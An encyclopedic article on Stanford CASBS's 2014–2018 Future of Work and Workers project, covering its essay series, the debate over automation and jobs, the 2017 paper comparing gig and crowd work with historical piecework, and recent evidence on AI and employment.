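# The Future of Work and Workers project at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (2014–2018)

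## What the project was, who took part and what it produced

The Future of Work and Workers was a research and convening project at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS), a residential research center at Stanford University. The political scientist Margaret Levi, then the center's director, led the project from 2014 to 2018. Participants studied how work was changing around the world and what the changes meant for people, businesses, politics and economies. Their two main public outputs were a series of short essays in the magazine *Pacific Standard* in 2015 and a 2017 paper that compared jobs arranged online with piecework, the older practice of paying people by the unit of output. The Rockefeller Foundation, the Ford Foundation and the Stanford Cyber Initiative funded the project, according to the CASBS project page, *The Future of Work and Workers (2014-18)*.

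The Ford Foundation set up CASBS in 1954, and the center became part of Stanford in 2008. Its main program is a fellowship that frees about 40 scholars a year from teaching and committee work. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the philosopher John Rawls both held one. *Research That Informs and Transforms*, a 2016 CASBS brochure, presents workshops and multi-year projects as a second main part of the center's work. The Future of Work and Workers was one of these projects, which brought in people from business, government and nonprofits as well as academics.

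Much of the discussion concerned jobs that people get through software, and a few terms recur. Crowd work means information tasks, such as labeling images, that clients distribute online to many dispersed workers. Gig work means one-off jobs, such as driving or cleaning, that people get through an online platform. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, price, monitor or rate work, or to discipline workers, on a platform or in a warehouse. Worker voice is workers' ability to influence the terms of their work, through unions or other means.

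### Why a scholar of unions turned to computer science

Levi came to the subject from research on organized labor. Her book with John Ahlquist, *In the Interest of Others*, is about unions whose members made sacrifices for people outside the union. *The Future of Work: A Future Like the Past*, her essay for the magazine series, describes the docks of the 1920s and 1930s, where a hiring manager chose men for temporary work, played favorites, and turned away communists and union organizers. Levi expected post-industrial societies to return to casual jobs without benefits or rights. She also thought the old industrial workers had one advantage over today's workers because they met on the factory floor.

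People who find work through an app may never meet a colleague, and the app's design determines things a union might once have bargained over, such as who gets which job. Levi told Stanford News, in *Research center at Stanford uses social science inquiry to tackle solutions*, that the group was combining computer science with social science to design better ways of matching employers and employees that would also give workers "voice and bargaining power". She wanted to know what voice could mean "in an environment where unions have basically disappeared".

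The same article named four collaborators. Michael Bernstein, a Stanford computer scientist, designs the crowdsourcing systems that crowd work runs on. He wrote the 2017 paper with Levi and Ali Alkhatib, then a doctoral candidate in computer science. Melissa Valentine, of Stanford's department of management science and engineering, studies organizations by observing them closely over time, and has worked with Bernstein on how computing changes the way firms are structured. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster who taught at Stanford, helped Levi convene the project's meetings and wrote for the essay series. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was a justice of the California Supreme Court and a former Stanford law professor. He also chaired the CASBS board, but Stanford News did not say what part he played in the project.

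There is little record of the project's meetings. CASBS's *Workshops 2015-16* lists a workshop on October 2–3, 2015, which Levi and Saffo convened with Rockefeller support as part of "a series of meetings". Its topics included technological change, skill preparation, and how norms differ across generations and groups around the world. According to CASBS's *Symposium Series 2015-2016*, two fellows then in residence, the historian Louis Hyman and the public-policy scholar Natasha Iskander, spoke at a public symposium on the project's theme on April 19, 2016.

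Only one working group appears in CASBS's accounts of the project. Levi (2016), in *Director's Message, Fall 2016*, described a meeting of its "core participants" that spring but did not name them or mention any subgroups. By then they had used up the Rockefeller grant, which had paid for the first year and a half, and they had to decide whether to continue and what CASBS could add to a subject that had become very popular. They concluded that their real topic was "moral economies", meaning the obligations among a society's people, government, businesses and nonprofits. That idea later extended beyond the project. Meanwhile, the work on labor continued, and Levi (2017), in *Director's Message, Summer 2017*, reported that CASBS had won a grant that year from Stanford's engineering school to build research collaborations on automation and society.

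### How the essay series worked

The project asked everyone it invited to write what worried or excited them most about the future of work and workers, and which changes would matter most. *Pacific Standard* began publishing the answers on August 3, 2015, and added a new column each weekday for several months. According to its *Letter From the Editor* (2015), the magazine also built a commenting system so that readers could post their own answers and respond to contributors. The November/December 2015 print issue combined reported features with excerpts from the online columns. *The Future of Work* (2015), a four-page spread in that issue, quoted 14 of the contributors.

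Pacific Standard's archive of the series, *The Future of Work and Workers*, lists 89 essays. CASBS gives the number as "nearly 100", and Levi wrote of "more than 80".

The most unusual thing about the project was its range of authors. Travis Kalanick, then chief executive of Uber, wrote on independence and flexibility. Richard Trumka, president of the American union federation AFL-CIO, and Craig Becker, its general counsel, argued that labor law had to catch up. Evangelina Argueta, who organized factory workers for a union confederation in Honduras, wrote about the risks of industrial globalization. The AI researchers included Sebastian Thrun, who had led the development of Google's self-driving car, and Nils Nilsson, an emeritus professor at Stanford. Other authors included sitting US senator Mark Warner, Nobel-winning economist Robert Solow, a former premier of Taiwan, and a recording artist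 who was also an investor.

The collection shows how widely informed people disagreed in 2015, and because their expectations were recorded at a known date, readers can now compare them with events. It cannot establish that any of the expectations was right. The organizers chose whom to invite, and the contributors wrote short opinion pieces without shared evidence or a shared method. A count of how many feared automation would therefore be weak evidence about automation, or even about expert opinion in general.

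The series also leaned toward academic authors, with more than half of the essays coming from people with university posts and about a dozen from people then attached to Stanford or CASBS. Two staff members of the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for the series, wrote one of the columns. Uber's chief executive contributed a column, but none of the biographies in the archive identifies an author as an Uber driver or as someone who did crowd work for a living. Researchers who had studied such workers, including Mary Gray of Microsoft Research and Alex Rosenblat of the institute Data & Society, wrote about them.

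### Contacts with policymakers

According to Levi (2018), in *Director's Message, Winter 2018*, the project drew visits from members of the German parliament, a Danish business confederation, and US Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado and his staff. Stanford News reported that the essays had attracted their interest and that they came to discuss the future of work with scholars at the center. Levi also credited the project with an invitation to co-chair a meeting on technology and the future of work for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences and Britain's Royal Society.

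Both accounts come from Stanford and are good evidence that the visits took place. Neither links a visit to a bill, a vote or a changed position in Germany, Denmark or Washington, so the project's effect on what the policymakers it met did remains unknown.

In 2019 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, created a Future of Work Commission by executive order to recommend how the state should respond to technological change. Bernstein gave evidence to it that September. *Stanford professors help guide policymakers in shaping the future of work* (2019), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, reported that he described software that lets organizations assemble online for a single project and then disband, and said he was increasingly uncomfortable building it unless workers' conditions improved. He asked the commissioners whether they would be happy for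 their own child to join such a workforce, and thought many people would say no. He had helped build tools for online workers to organize and to certify one another's skills, but told the commission that these were "simply not enough".

Valentine spoke about white-collar work at the commission's second session, on October 10, 2019. She explained that companies had traditionally divided decisions among people by their place on an organizational chart, but data scientists now preferred to let an algorithm search for solutions across the whole organization. Software links between departments were also replacing the staff who used to coordinate them. People could then end up moving from one temporary project to the next. Valentine borrowed the sociologist Jerry Davis's comparison of the parts of such a company to Lego blocks. An entrepreneur can snap them together at will, but a worker is one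 of the blocks and may no longer fit the next structure. Stanford HAI's *Augmentative AI and the future of work* (2019) recorded her advice that researchers and developers keep close track of what workers go through.

This testimony may not reflect the project's influence. Both professors spoke after the project had ended, and both drew on their own research programs. The commission was also linked to Stanford through one of its members, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who co-directed the university's AI institute. It heard from many others too, including Google's chief economist and a former Amazon warehouse worker who had felt dehumanized by the software that monitored him.

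The briefing for the October session, Institute for the Future's *Technological Change and its Impact on Work* (2019), took up one of the project's central concerns. It described algorithmic management as already emerging, with software that set targets, supervised performance and decided whom to hire and fire. Its recommended reading list had four reports, from MIT, McKinsey, the Council on Foreign Relations and a separate commission called Shift, but nothing from CASBS.

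### What followed at CASBS

The idea of moral economies from the spring of 2016 became the center's next large undertaking. Levi set it out in an April 2018 paper on a new moral economy. By October, the successor program, Creating a New Moral Political Economy, had initial support from the Hewlett Foundation and the Berggruen Institute, according to CASBS (2018). Its subject was much wider than work, as participants sought an alternative to both Keynesian and free-market frameworks for running a capitalist democracy. The future of work was no longer among the center's three main areas that Levi (2019) named in *Director's Message, Spring 2019*. According to CASBS's *Moral Political Economy*, the program grew into a network of more than 100 people, with working groups on subjects including decent jobs and supply chains.

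Some of the labor questions carried over into the program. In *A Moral Political Economy*, a 2021 book from the program, Carugati and Levi treated the undermining of unions as a loss of "worker voice and power". The fullest statement came in the Winter 2023 issue of *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which Levi and Farrell guest-edited under the title *Creating a New Moral Political Economy*. The issue has eleven lead essays, each with two shorter responses. Ahlquist's essay is on making decent jobs, another covers working conditions in supply chains during the pandemic, and a third is about the moral economy of a society that sorts people by algorithm. Besides Levi, six authors from the 2015 series wrote for the issue, and so did Cuéllar. None of the lead essays is mainly about gig work, crowd work or job loss to automation.

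The issue's introduction, by Levi and the CASBS program director Zachary Ugolnik, develops the idea of a community of fate, which Levi had drawn from her work on unions. Members of such a community see their futures as bound together and will act on one another's behalf, even for strangers who are unlikely to return the favor. Levi and Ugolnik wanted to extend it well beyond a single union or workplace. They also reported that several participants in the program had joined the Biden administration, which had tried to carry out some of their proposals. No one claimed as much influence for the earlier project, but this claim comes from the organizers themselves and concerns its successor.

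CASBS still hosted occasional discussions of labor. A conference held there in February 2020 addressed how workers might regain bargaining power and included a session on steering innovation in their favor. The program, *Labor, Technology and Growth* (2020) from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, lists Levi as a commentator on a panel about gig work and the shifting balance between labor and capital. CASBS's *Humans, Nature, and Machines* describes a later CASBS program whose inquiry into sustainability included how automation would transform jobs.

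Cuéllar became the center's director in July 2026 and left the next month to lead policy and government relations at the AI company Anthropic, according to Social Science Space's *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role* (2026). Lara Tiedens, the interim director before him, took the post permanently on September 1, according to Stanford News' *Lara Tiedens appointed as CASBS director* (2026).

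None of the programs on the center's website in mid-2026 was specifically about AI and labor, although fellows choose their own topics and may well work on it. The site menu on CASBS's *Director's Messages* page did include an institute that deals with AI as a research method for social scientists. Elsewhere at Stanford, in October 2026, Stanford HAI publicized dashboards from its Digital Economy Lab that measure how AI adoption is changing employment.

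## Whether automation would leave too little work

Several contributors to the 2015 essays asked whether machines would eventually leave people with too little paid work. The computer scientists Nils Nilsson and Moshe Vardi expected machines to take over much of what people do. The economist Dean Baker thought the worry was misplaced, and Paul Saffo pointed out that forecasters had given the same warning in the 1930s and the 1960s. The contributors disagreed less about who would get the extra income if machines made the economy richer.

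### The case that machines will take the work

In *Automation's Effect on Jobs*, Nilsson drew on nearly 50 years of AI research. His first premise is that "strong AI", which could do every cognitive and physical task a human can, is attainable. His second is that machines will be able to do many of the new jobs that appear, which was his reply to the usual reassurance that automation has always created more jobs than it destroyed. His third is that employers will not hesitate to replace workers with machines that cost less and are easier to manage.

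If all three premises hold, output can keep rising while employment does not. Normally, when a machine replaces a worker, the savings go to customers or owners, who spend them on something else, and somebody gets a job making it. Under Nilsson's second premise, a machine would make that too. He therefore expected the country to be much richer but still have lasting unemployment, especially among people with little education. Rebuilding roads and schools would put some people back to work, but only until machines could do those jobs too.

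A machine that can do a job may still cost more than a person, so the argument also depends on machines getting cheaper. In *Who Owns the Robot in Your Future Work Life?*, the Harvard economist Richard Freeman proposed three "laws": robots become better substitutes for workers as AI improves, their cost falls over time, and wages therefore fall in the occupations they enter. This prediction differs somewhat from Nilsson's, because people competing with a machine might keep their jobs but earn less, in which case the unemployment rate would not show the harm.

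Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, used driving to show how quickly expert opinion can become outdated. In 2004 economists argued that machines were unlikely to take over driving in the near future. A year later a Stanford vehicle drove itself more than 100 miles along an unrehearsed desert trail. In *But What Will Humans Do?*, Vardi forecast that within 30 years human driving on public roads would be quaint and perhaps illegal. He also believed that by 2045 machines would be able to do much of the work humans do.

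The question in Vardi's title is only partly about money. He could imagine governments supporting billions of people in lives of leisure, but this reminded him of the free bread and entertainment that Rome gave its masses. He believed that work is essential to human well-being, so even if income were distributed fairly, it would still be unclear whether people could live well without work.

### Baker's case from productivity

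Baker, co-director of the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington, showed in *Don't Blame the Robots* that growth in US productivity, or output per hour of work, was slowing. Productivity grew 2.9% a year from 1995 to 2005 but only 1.4% a year from 2005 to 2014, and less than 1% in the last two years. If robots were replacing workers, it should have been rising fast, because companies would be making the same goods with far fewer people.

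Baker also argued that faster growth would be welcome. Productivity rose almost 3% a year from 1947 to 1973, when unemployment averaged less than 5% and median family income more than doubled. If the economy did need fewer hours of work, people could share the work by each working less. Workers in Germany worked 25% fewer hours than Americans, and he calculated that German hours would give the United States one-third more jobs for the same level of demand. For example, if 100 people cut their week from 40 hours to 30, it would take 133 people to work the same 4,000 hours.

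The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that employers can divide up the jobs and that the unemployed have the skills to fill them. It also leaves out pay. Someone who works 25% fewer hours at the same hourly rate earns 25% less, and needs a raise of one-third to make up the difference. If hourly pay rose as fast as productivity, faster productivity growth would bring that raise sooner, in about 10 years at the 1995–2005 rate compared with about 21 years at the 2005–2014 rate.

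Workers had not been receiving it. Solow reported in *Why Wages Aren't Keeping Up* that productivity outside farming had risen 12.3% in ten years, while workers' real pay and benefits had risen 5.1%. At that rate of pay growth, the one-third raise would take nearly 60 years.

Solow's explanation is based on what he called rent, the income a firm earns because something protects it from competition. Most estimates of it range from 10% to 30% of GDP. Neither workers nor shareholders have a natural claim to it, so they bargain over it, and Solow suggested that labor had been losing for decades as unions declined and employers hardened their attitudes. Temporary and contract workers have even less of a claim. He admitted that the idea was hard to test because nobody can measure rent directly, and that technology and foreign competition had also held wages down.

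Baker gives strong evidence that robots were not causing mass unemployment in 2015. His evidence is less decisive about smaller effects, because average productivity can hide changes in a single occupation. Workers who lose factory jobs and move into low-productivity services also pull the average down, which could mask some displacement. Nilsson claimed that automation was already having "profound effects" on employment, and Baker's figures count against that claim if Nilsson meant the whole economy. They do not address Nilsson's main argument, which was about machines that did not yet exist. Baker himself said that economists had been terrible at predicting changes in productivity, so a decade of slow productivity growth is a poor guide to the next one.

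### Whether history is a guide

Saffo's *We Have Been Here Before* went back to 1965, when the federal government reported that automation was wiping out 35,000 jobs a week. Within a few years, new jobs had more than made up for the losses. Saffo argued that this happened because every new abundance creates a new scarcity. Computers made information plentiful, for example, and employers then needed people who could make sense of it. He expected work to change beyond recognition over several decades, but slowly enough for society to cope.

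His weakest example is the fall in US unemployment from 25% in 1933 to under 2% in 1944, which he noted was helped by the Second World War. The war put millions of people into uniform and munitions plants, so the fall is weak evidence on whether markets replace lost jobs by themselves.

Precedent cannot refute Nilsson's second premise either. Earlier machines left plenty of tasks that only people could do, and displaced workers moved into them. Saffo's pattern will continue if meeting the next scarcities also requires people. He noted that it could fail if companies never create the jobs. When Facebook went public in 2012, it had annual revenue of $3.7 billion and, by his count, barely 2,400 employees.

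All of them could agree that the gains might go to a few. Nilsson asked whether only people with well-paid jobs that machines could not do would be able to afford the new abundance. Baker feared that corporations and a small group of well-placed workers would take most of the gains, partly because technology helped firms such as Uber avoid labor law. He blamed politics and wanted a full-employment policy, with a weaker dollar to reduce the trade deficit and a central bank that did not raise interest rates until inflation was clearly present. When workers are scarce, they can bargain for a share of productivity growth, as they did in the late 1990s.

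That policy depends on employers needing people to meet the demand that extra spending creates, a point Nilsson disputed. If a machine can meet that demand more cheaply, the spending mostly buys more machine output. Baker later wrote on his blog that nobody need worry about running out of jobs, because people can always work shorter hours or the government can send out checks. Nilsson also listed shorter workweeks and direct payments among his remedies, so the two were closer on policy than their titles suggest.

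### What has happened to jobs since 2022

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a widely discussed study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks, and compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

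They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew about 6%, and even the most exposed group of occupations grew about 4%. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10% in the other three. Employment of exposed young workers was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

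Firms did this mainly by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, which resembles Saffo's warning about jobs that never appear. The evidence so far gives less support to Freeman's third law, as base pay has barely diverged between more and less exposed occupations. That could change, since wages adjust slowly and the data leave out bonuses and stock. Nilsson expected the least educated to suffer most, but the declines are in occupations that rely on the kind of formal, written knowledge that colleges teach. The declines are also concentrated where people use AI to do tasks outright rather than to help with them.

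How much of this is due to AI is in dispute. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argued that the slump began too early to be due to AI. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. Among 238 million US job postings, they found that vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March.

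They also showed how a general hiring freeze can look as though it targets young workers. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year, the 22–25 group shrinks by a quarter because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. Actual postings for junior and senior jobs had fallen roughly in parallel.

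Brynjolfsson and his coauthors first answered the interest-rate argument in a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, and added further tests in their August revision. After they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the estimated gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 18 percentage points. The shortfall had also grown from 15% to 19% over the previous year, well after rates had peaked. However, their sensitivity measure uses pre-2020 data and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

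Two other results are reasons for more caution. Once Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap fell to 9. Either something other than AI has hurt the job market for graduates, or AI is affecting graduates because it is good at what they learned. In a national Census Bureau survey, the gap for 2022 to 2024 was only about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 in the payroll data, although the two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them.

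Given the dates, AI probably did not start the hiring slump, but it is a more plausible reason for the gap's continued growth. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review of the evidence from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), came to a similar view, noting that both the models and their adoption had advanced a great deal by 2024. However, it found little effect across the whole labor market. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed.

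Call centers are a useful test because chatbots answer routine questions well. SIEPR noted that in the US payroll data, employment of young customer service representatives has fallen notably since late 2022, while employment of older ones has held steady or grown. The occupation has therefore become harder to enter, though it has not disappeared.

The Philippines, where many foreign companies send this kind of work, has kept adding jobs. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reported industry association figures showing that the country's contact centers had 1.68 million full-time workers, up 4%. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) put employment in the wider outsourcing industry at about 1.9 million in 2025. Employers may be moving work to a cheaper country even as they need fewer people overall, so Philippine growth does not rule out a decline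 elsewhere. The growth also may not last, as *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) found that the industry's job growth slowed while its revenue was still rising.

Baker's test is whether productivity has jumped, and most employers have yet to see a jump from AI. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey cited by SIEPR, 80% of executives said their AI investments had not yet changed their headcount or improved productivity. But in one call center study SIEPR reviewed, an AI assistant raised workers' output by 15% overall and by about 30% among novices. Companies often have to reorganize before such gains reach the national figures, and measured productivity can even fall while they do. Computers spread through American offices in the 1980s, but the productivity gains became visible only in the late 1990s. The lack of a jump therefore suggests that automation has not yet displaced workers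 on a large scale, but it is poor evidence about the next ten years.

Nilsson's first premise is now much closer to true, at least for work done on a computer. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. This progress also strengthens his second premise, because in Saffo's account a generation of knowledge workers followed the people displaced by earlier machines, and knowledge work is what AI now does best. Success in mathematics is no evidence that machines can do physical jobs such as nursing or plumbing.

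His premise about employers has the least support so far. About 20% of US firms use AI, according to the Census Bureau, and most of those use it for only a few functions. 5% report any effect on employment, and gains are as common as losses.

### How to spread the gains

In response to his own third law, Freeman proposed making workers part owners of the machines. He wanted better tax breaks for employee stock ownership, which then covered 14 million Americans, and an advantage in government purchasing for firms that shared ownership or profits. He also wanted to let companies deduct the cost of profit-sharing and stock options only if every employee could take part.

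These measures mostly reach people through an employer, which is a problem in the cases that worried him. His opening example was a driver who loses business to driverless taxis. Shares in the old taxi company would not help the driver, because the profits would go to the owners of the driverless one. A graduate who is never hired would have no employer to get shares from.

In *A Proposal for the Age of Automation*, Jerry Kaplan, who taught the ethics of AI at Stanford, proposed that the government lend directly to citizens, through cheap or interest-free loans they could use only to invest. His model was the Homestead Act of 1862, which gave settlers land they had worked for five years. He wanted to distribute new wealth as the economy created it and leave existing fortunes alone. US assets were worth about $225 trillion and doubling every 40 years, so there would be nearly 2% more to distribute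 each year.

His figures also show that this would work slowly. Growth at that rate adds about $4 trillion a year, or about $12,000 for each American in 2015. Even if the government handed out all of it, a 5% return would give each person only $600 a year at first. The sum would grow over decades, but someone who lost a job early on would need other help.

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, argued in *Stop the Stealing and Pay Us for Our Online Data* that the programs replacing workers are built from what people produce, such as the translations, reviews and posts they put online. On this view, people still do much of the work, but companies have stopped paying them for it. Lanier proposed valuing each person's data by how much worse a program would be without it, and then letting people set their own prices. He thought billions of tiny payments could add up to a basic income.

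Lanier's formula could pay each person close to nothing, even if the data as a whole were very valuable, because a translation program trained on data from millions of people would be almost exactly as good without any one person's data. People might get more by withholding their data as a group, which returns to Solow's point about bargaining power.

Nilsson suggested stock ownership for all citizens alongside a negative income tax, under which the government pays people whose income falls below a set level. The tax would reach even someone with no job, no shares and no valuable data. But it depends on voters' continued willingness to fund it, whereas shares are their owner's property.

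Saffo doubted that Americans would ever agree to a guaranteed minimum income. A movement of engineers had proposed something like it in the 1930s, and a committee of activists and scholars asked the government for one in the mid-1960s, without success. He thought the country's belief in the work ethic would make it "as hard a sell as Leninism". This is a forecast about politics, not an argument that the payments would fail. The forecast is based on decades when most people who wanted a job could eventually find one, and voters might change their minds if that stopped being true.

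## What the history of piecework predicts for gig and crowd work

The project's main scholarly output was *Examining Crowd Work and Gig Work Through The Historical Lens of Piecework* (2017). In it, Alkhatib, Bernstein and Levi argued that crowd work and gig work, which were already spreading, are a new form of piecework. They called the two together "on-demand work".

The clearest similarity to piecework is in pay, because platforms such as Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, pay by the task. According to the authors, people are also drawn to both kinds of work because they can choose their hours, and both let employers use people without professional training by building the expertise into the process.

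Alkhatib and his coauthors compared historical scholarship on piecework with computing research on crowd work, without collecting new data. They asked what had allowed piecework to grow, what had limited it, and whether software had changed those conditions. This approach can reveal causes that a study of today's platforms would miss, but its predictions depend on the quality of the historical scholarship.

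### The history behind the paper

In the first half of the 19th century, the English astronomer George Airy needed tables that sailors could use to find their position from the stars. The calculations seemed to require people with a thorough education in mathematics. Airy broke them into steps that teenagers with some algebra could do, and sent the work out by mail. Two of these human "computers" did each calculation and another person compared their answers. Airy dismissed them when they reached 23, and they then struggled to find jobs where their experience counted. They had little contact with one another and so little chance to organize.

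London's match workers, many of them teenage women, did know one another. They worked in factories with white phosphorus, which could disfigure or kill them, and their employer deducted fines from their wages. According to the TUC's *Match Women's Strike*, 1,400 of them walked out in July 1888. The socialist writer Annie Besant had publicized their conditions, and her article brought in money for the strike fund, but Louise Raw found that the strike's leaders were workers themselves. The workers already pooled money to buy clothes and shared a hat for Friday night dates. Their strike was one of the earliest and most famous to succeed.

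Alkhatib and colleagues wrote that union membership grew from 20% of eligible workers to over 60% in the 30 years after the strike. Their source, Webb and Webb's *The History of Trade Unionism* (1920), counted only adult men in manual jobs, so the figures leave out the women who went on strike. Wrigley (1991) cited later estimates that are much lower. One put membership at about 17% of adult manual workers in 1910, and another found that unions first reached half of the UK's working population in 1974. If the 1910 estimate is right, most of the growth the Webbs described came more than 20 years after the strike, so the strike is a doubtful explanation for it.

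Early in the 20th century, the Santa Fe Railway in the United States extended piecework to skilled repairs. Its "efficiency experts" set a standard time for each of thousands of operations, and the company based pay on those times. This took a large staff of clerks and inspectors.

During the Second World War, factories replaced drafted men with women who had never had access to apprenticeships, and trained each in one part of a skilled job. Women's share of employment in British engineering rose from 10% in 1939 to 35% in 1943, according to *Piecework versus Timework in British Wartime Engineering* (Hart, 2005). Piecework suited these narrower jobs because repetitive work is easy to count. It also helped firms keep their most productive workers when labor was scarce.

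### How quickly piecework declined

Alkhatib and colleagues reported that the share of metalworkers on piecework rose from 11% to 60% between 1938 and 1942, then fell to 8% by 1961. These figures appear to combine data from two countries. The rise comes from Hart and applies only to sheet metal working in Britain. For the fall, they cite Carlson's *Time rates tighten their grip on manufacturing industries* (1982), which covers American factories. Its closest figure is for the structural metal industry, where 8% of production workers were on incentive pay in 1961–68.

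British engineering as a whole changed much more slowly. *The Rises and Falls of Piecework-Timework Pay Differentials* (Hart and Roberts, 2025) found that the share of men on piecework stayed above 55% from 1926 to 1965 and averaged 66%. By 2001–2005, about 1% of machine operatives in similar industries were on piecework, according to IZA World of Labor's *The rise and fall of piecework*. In US manufacturing, the share of employees on piecework fell from 30% in the 1930s to 14% in the 1980s and less than 5% in 2003.

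Piecework remained the usual way to pay British engineering workers for at least 40 years. Someone who mistakenly believed that it had collapsed within 20 years of its wartime peak might expect platforms to abandon it fairly soon.

Alkhatib and colleagues gave three reasons for the decline of piecework: employers found subtler incentives, such as team rewards; industries that relied on piecework moved abroad; and jobs came to involve qualities that were hard to measure. Carlson emphasized machinery, since paying people to go faster makes little sense when a machine sets the pace. IZA World of Labor added the cost of negotiating new rates whenever a product changed. The NBER's *The Decline of 'Piece Rate' Compensation in Manufacturing* (2011) likewise linked the American decline to more varied products and stricter quality standards.

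### How complex the work can become

An employer who pays by the piece has to decide whether each piece is good enough. This is easy for a calculation or a sewn seam, but much harder for a design. When quantity is easier to measure than quality, workers have a reason to work fast and badly. The railway's experts could time a familiar repair, but they could not have set a standard time for scientific research, where nobody knows in advance how many attempts a problem will take.

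Software has removed some of the old limits on piecework. An Uber driver can follow a map on a phone, while London taxi drivers train hard for a test on the city's streets. Researchers have divided encyclopedia writing into small tasks that a crowd can do, and clients can hire programmers and designers through platforms such as Upwork. But software has done less to help people judge the results. The quality of a logo is partly a matter of taste, and clients tend to inflate their ratings of online workers.

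Alkhatib and colleagues therefore expected on-demand work to spread to far more fields than piecework had, but saw no compelling evidence that its results would be far more complex. In a 2017 talk on the paper, they said that managers can make a routine of building planes but not of fixing trains. A plane factory repeats the same steps, whereas a repair begins with finding out what is wrong.

This argument about evaluation is plausible, but it is hard to test as a forecast because the authors gave no measure of complexity and did not say what result would prove them wrong.

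### How finely companies can divide it

In the paper's account, employers learned in stages how to divide work. Airy gave parts of an expert's job to non-experts. Railways then priced skilled engineers' work task by task. The engineer Frederick Taylor and his followers timed workers with stopwatches to find faster methods, and wartime factories trained each person for a single narrow task.

Measurement used to limit how finely work could be divided, because a manager with a stopwatch could not usefully time every movement. A crowd work system can record every click and keystroke, and its designer can rearrange the "assembly line" by changing a few lines of code. Researchers have designed tasks that take a fraction of a second.

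Human attention now limits how finely a job can be divided. People need to understand what a task is for, and they lose time and concentration when they switch to another. For example, workers who each edit one paragraph of an article may make changes that do not fit together. Alkhatib and colleagues concluded that dividing a job further makes little sense once understanding a task takes more effort than doing it.

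Platforms can still divide work too finely, because they do not have to pay for all the time this wastes. Suppose a task pays $0.50 and takes three minutes. A worker who does 20 in an hour earns $10. If finding each task takes another two minutes, the worker can finish only 12 in an hour and earns $6, while the client still pays $0.50 per task.

In *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work*, Toxtli, Suri and Savage (2021) measured unpaid work with a browser extension that 100 Mechanical Turk workers used for a week while completing 40,903 tasks. Median pay was $3.76 an hour for time spent on tasks, but $2.83 when unpaid time was included. They estimated that unpaid work took up 33% of workers' time, though the drop in median pay corresponds to about 25%, or 20 unpaid minutes for every paid hour.

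Workers spent some of their unpaid time searching for tasks, but dealing with payments took the most time, including work on tasks that timed out before they could submit them. The researchers didn't count breaks or time spent reading instructions, so the true total may be higher.

Alkhatib and colleagues also predicted that platforms would start training people in very narrow parts of expert jobs, as wartime factories had. Later changes in factories give reason to doubt this. In the 1980s and 1990s, many American garment makers stopped paying each worker by the piece for a single sewing operation and instead paid group bonuses to teams whose members could do several. IZA World of Labor also described a large US shoe manufacturer that trained workers for a wider range of jobs and replaced piece rates with hourly pay. Productivity fell slightly, but the company saved enough on other costs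 to become more profitable. Platforms might also find that broader jobs work better, although they have less reason to save time that they do not pay for.

### How workers relate to employers and to each other

Early supporters of piecework thought it would align the interests of workers and managers, since both would gain from higher output. But workers often suspected that managers would use evidence of fast work against them, and some deliberately slowed down while efficiency experts timed them. Match workers, garment workers and coal miners took collective action over pay.

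The authors argued that independence made pieceworkers easier to exploit but also gave them a shared identity. Online workers have many of the same complaints but find it harder to act together. They come and go, many work part time, and a client may know them only by a string of letters and numbers. Factory strikers could block the gate and try to persuade others to join them, but people who refuse a task on Mechanical Turk cannot stop someone else from taking it.

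Researchers had already built two tools to help workers. Turkopticon lets Mechanical Turk workers review the clients who post tasks, so that others can avoid those who pay badly or reject good work. Dynamo gave workers a place to meet and plan collective action. Neither tool gives workers a way to enforce a strike.

Alkhatib and colleagues predicted that dispersed workers would struggle to act collectively until they had platforms for coordinating and exerting pressure. They suggested letting a group of workers remove a bad task from the marketplace, and giving human supervisors better tools so that software would not make every decision.

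The prediction is more convincing for crowd work than for driving. Drivers in the same city can meet, and they face the same local conditions. In Dissent's *Digital Piecework* (2020), the law professor Veena Dubal described a group text in which Uber drivers warned one another when the app showed high demand where there were no passengers. Such contacts have since contributed to organizing campaigns and new laws. Crowd workers may live in different countries and under different labor laws, so even a busy online forum gives them less of a basis for organizing.

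### The platform that the grant was meant to produce

The Stanford Cyber Initiative, which helped pay for the paper, had funded a more ambitious plan. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Collective Action and Governance in an Online Piecework Economy* describes fieldwork with data entry, domestic service and driving workers to learn how they organize and deal with algorithms. The team would then design and launch a new platform for gig workers to govern collectively.

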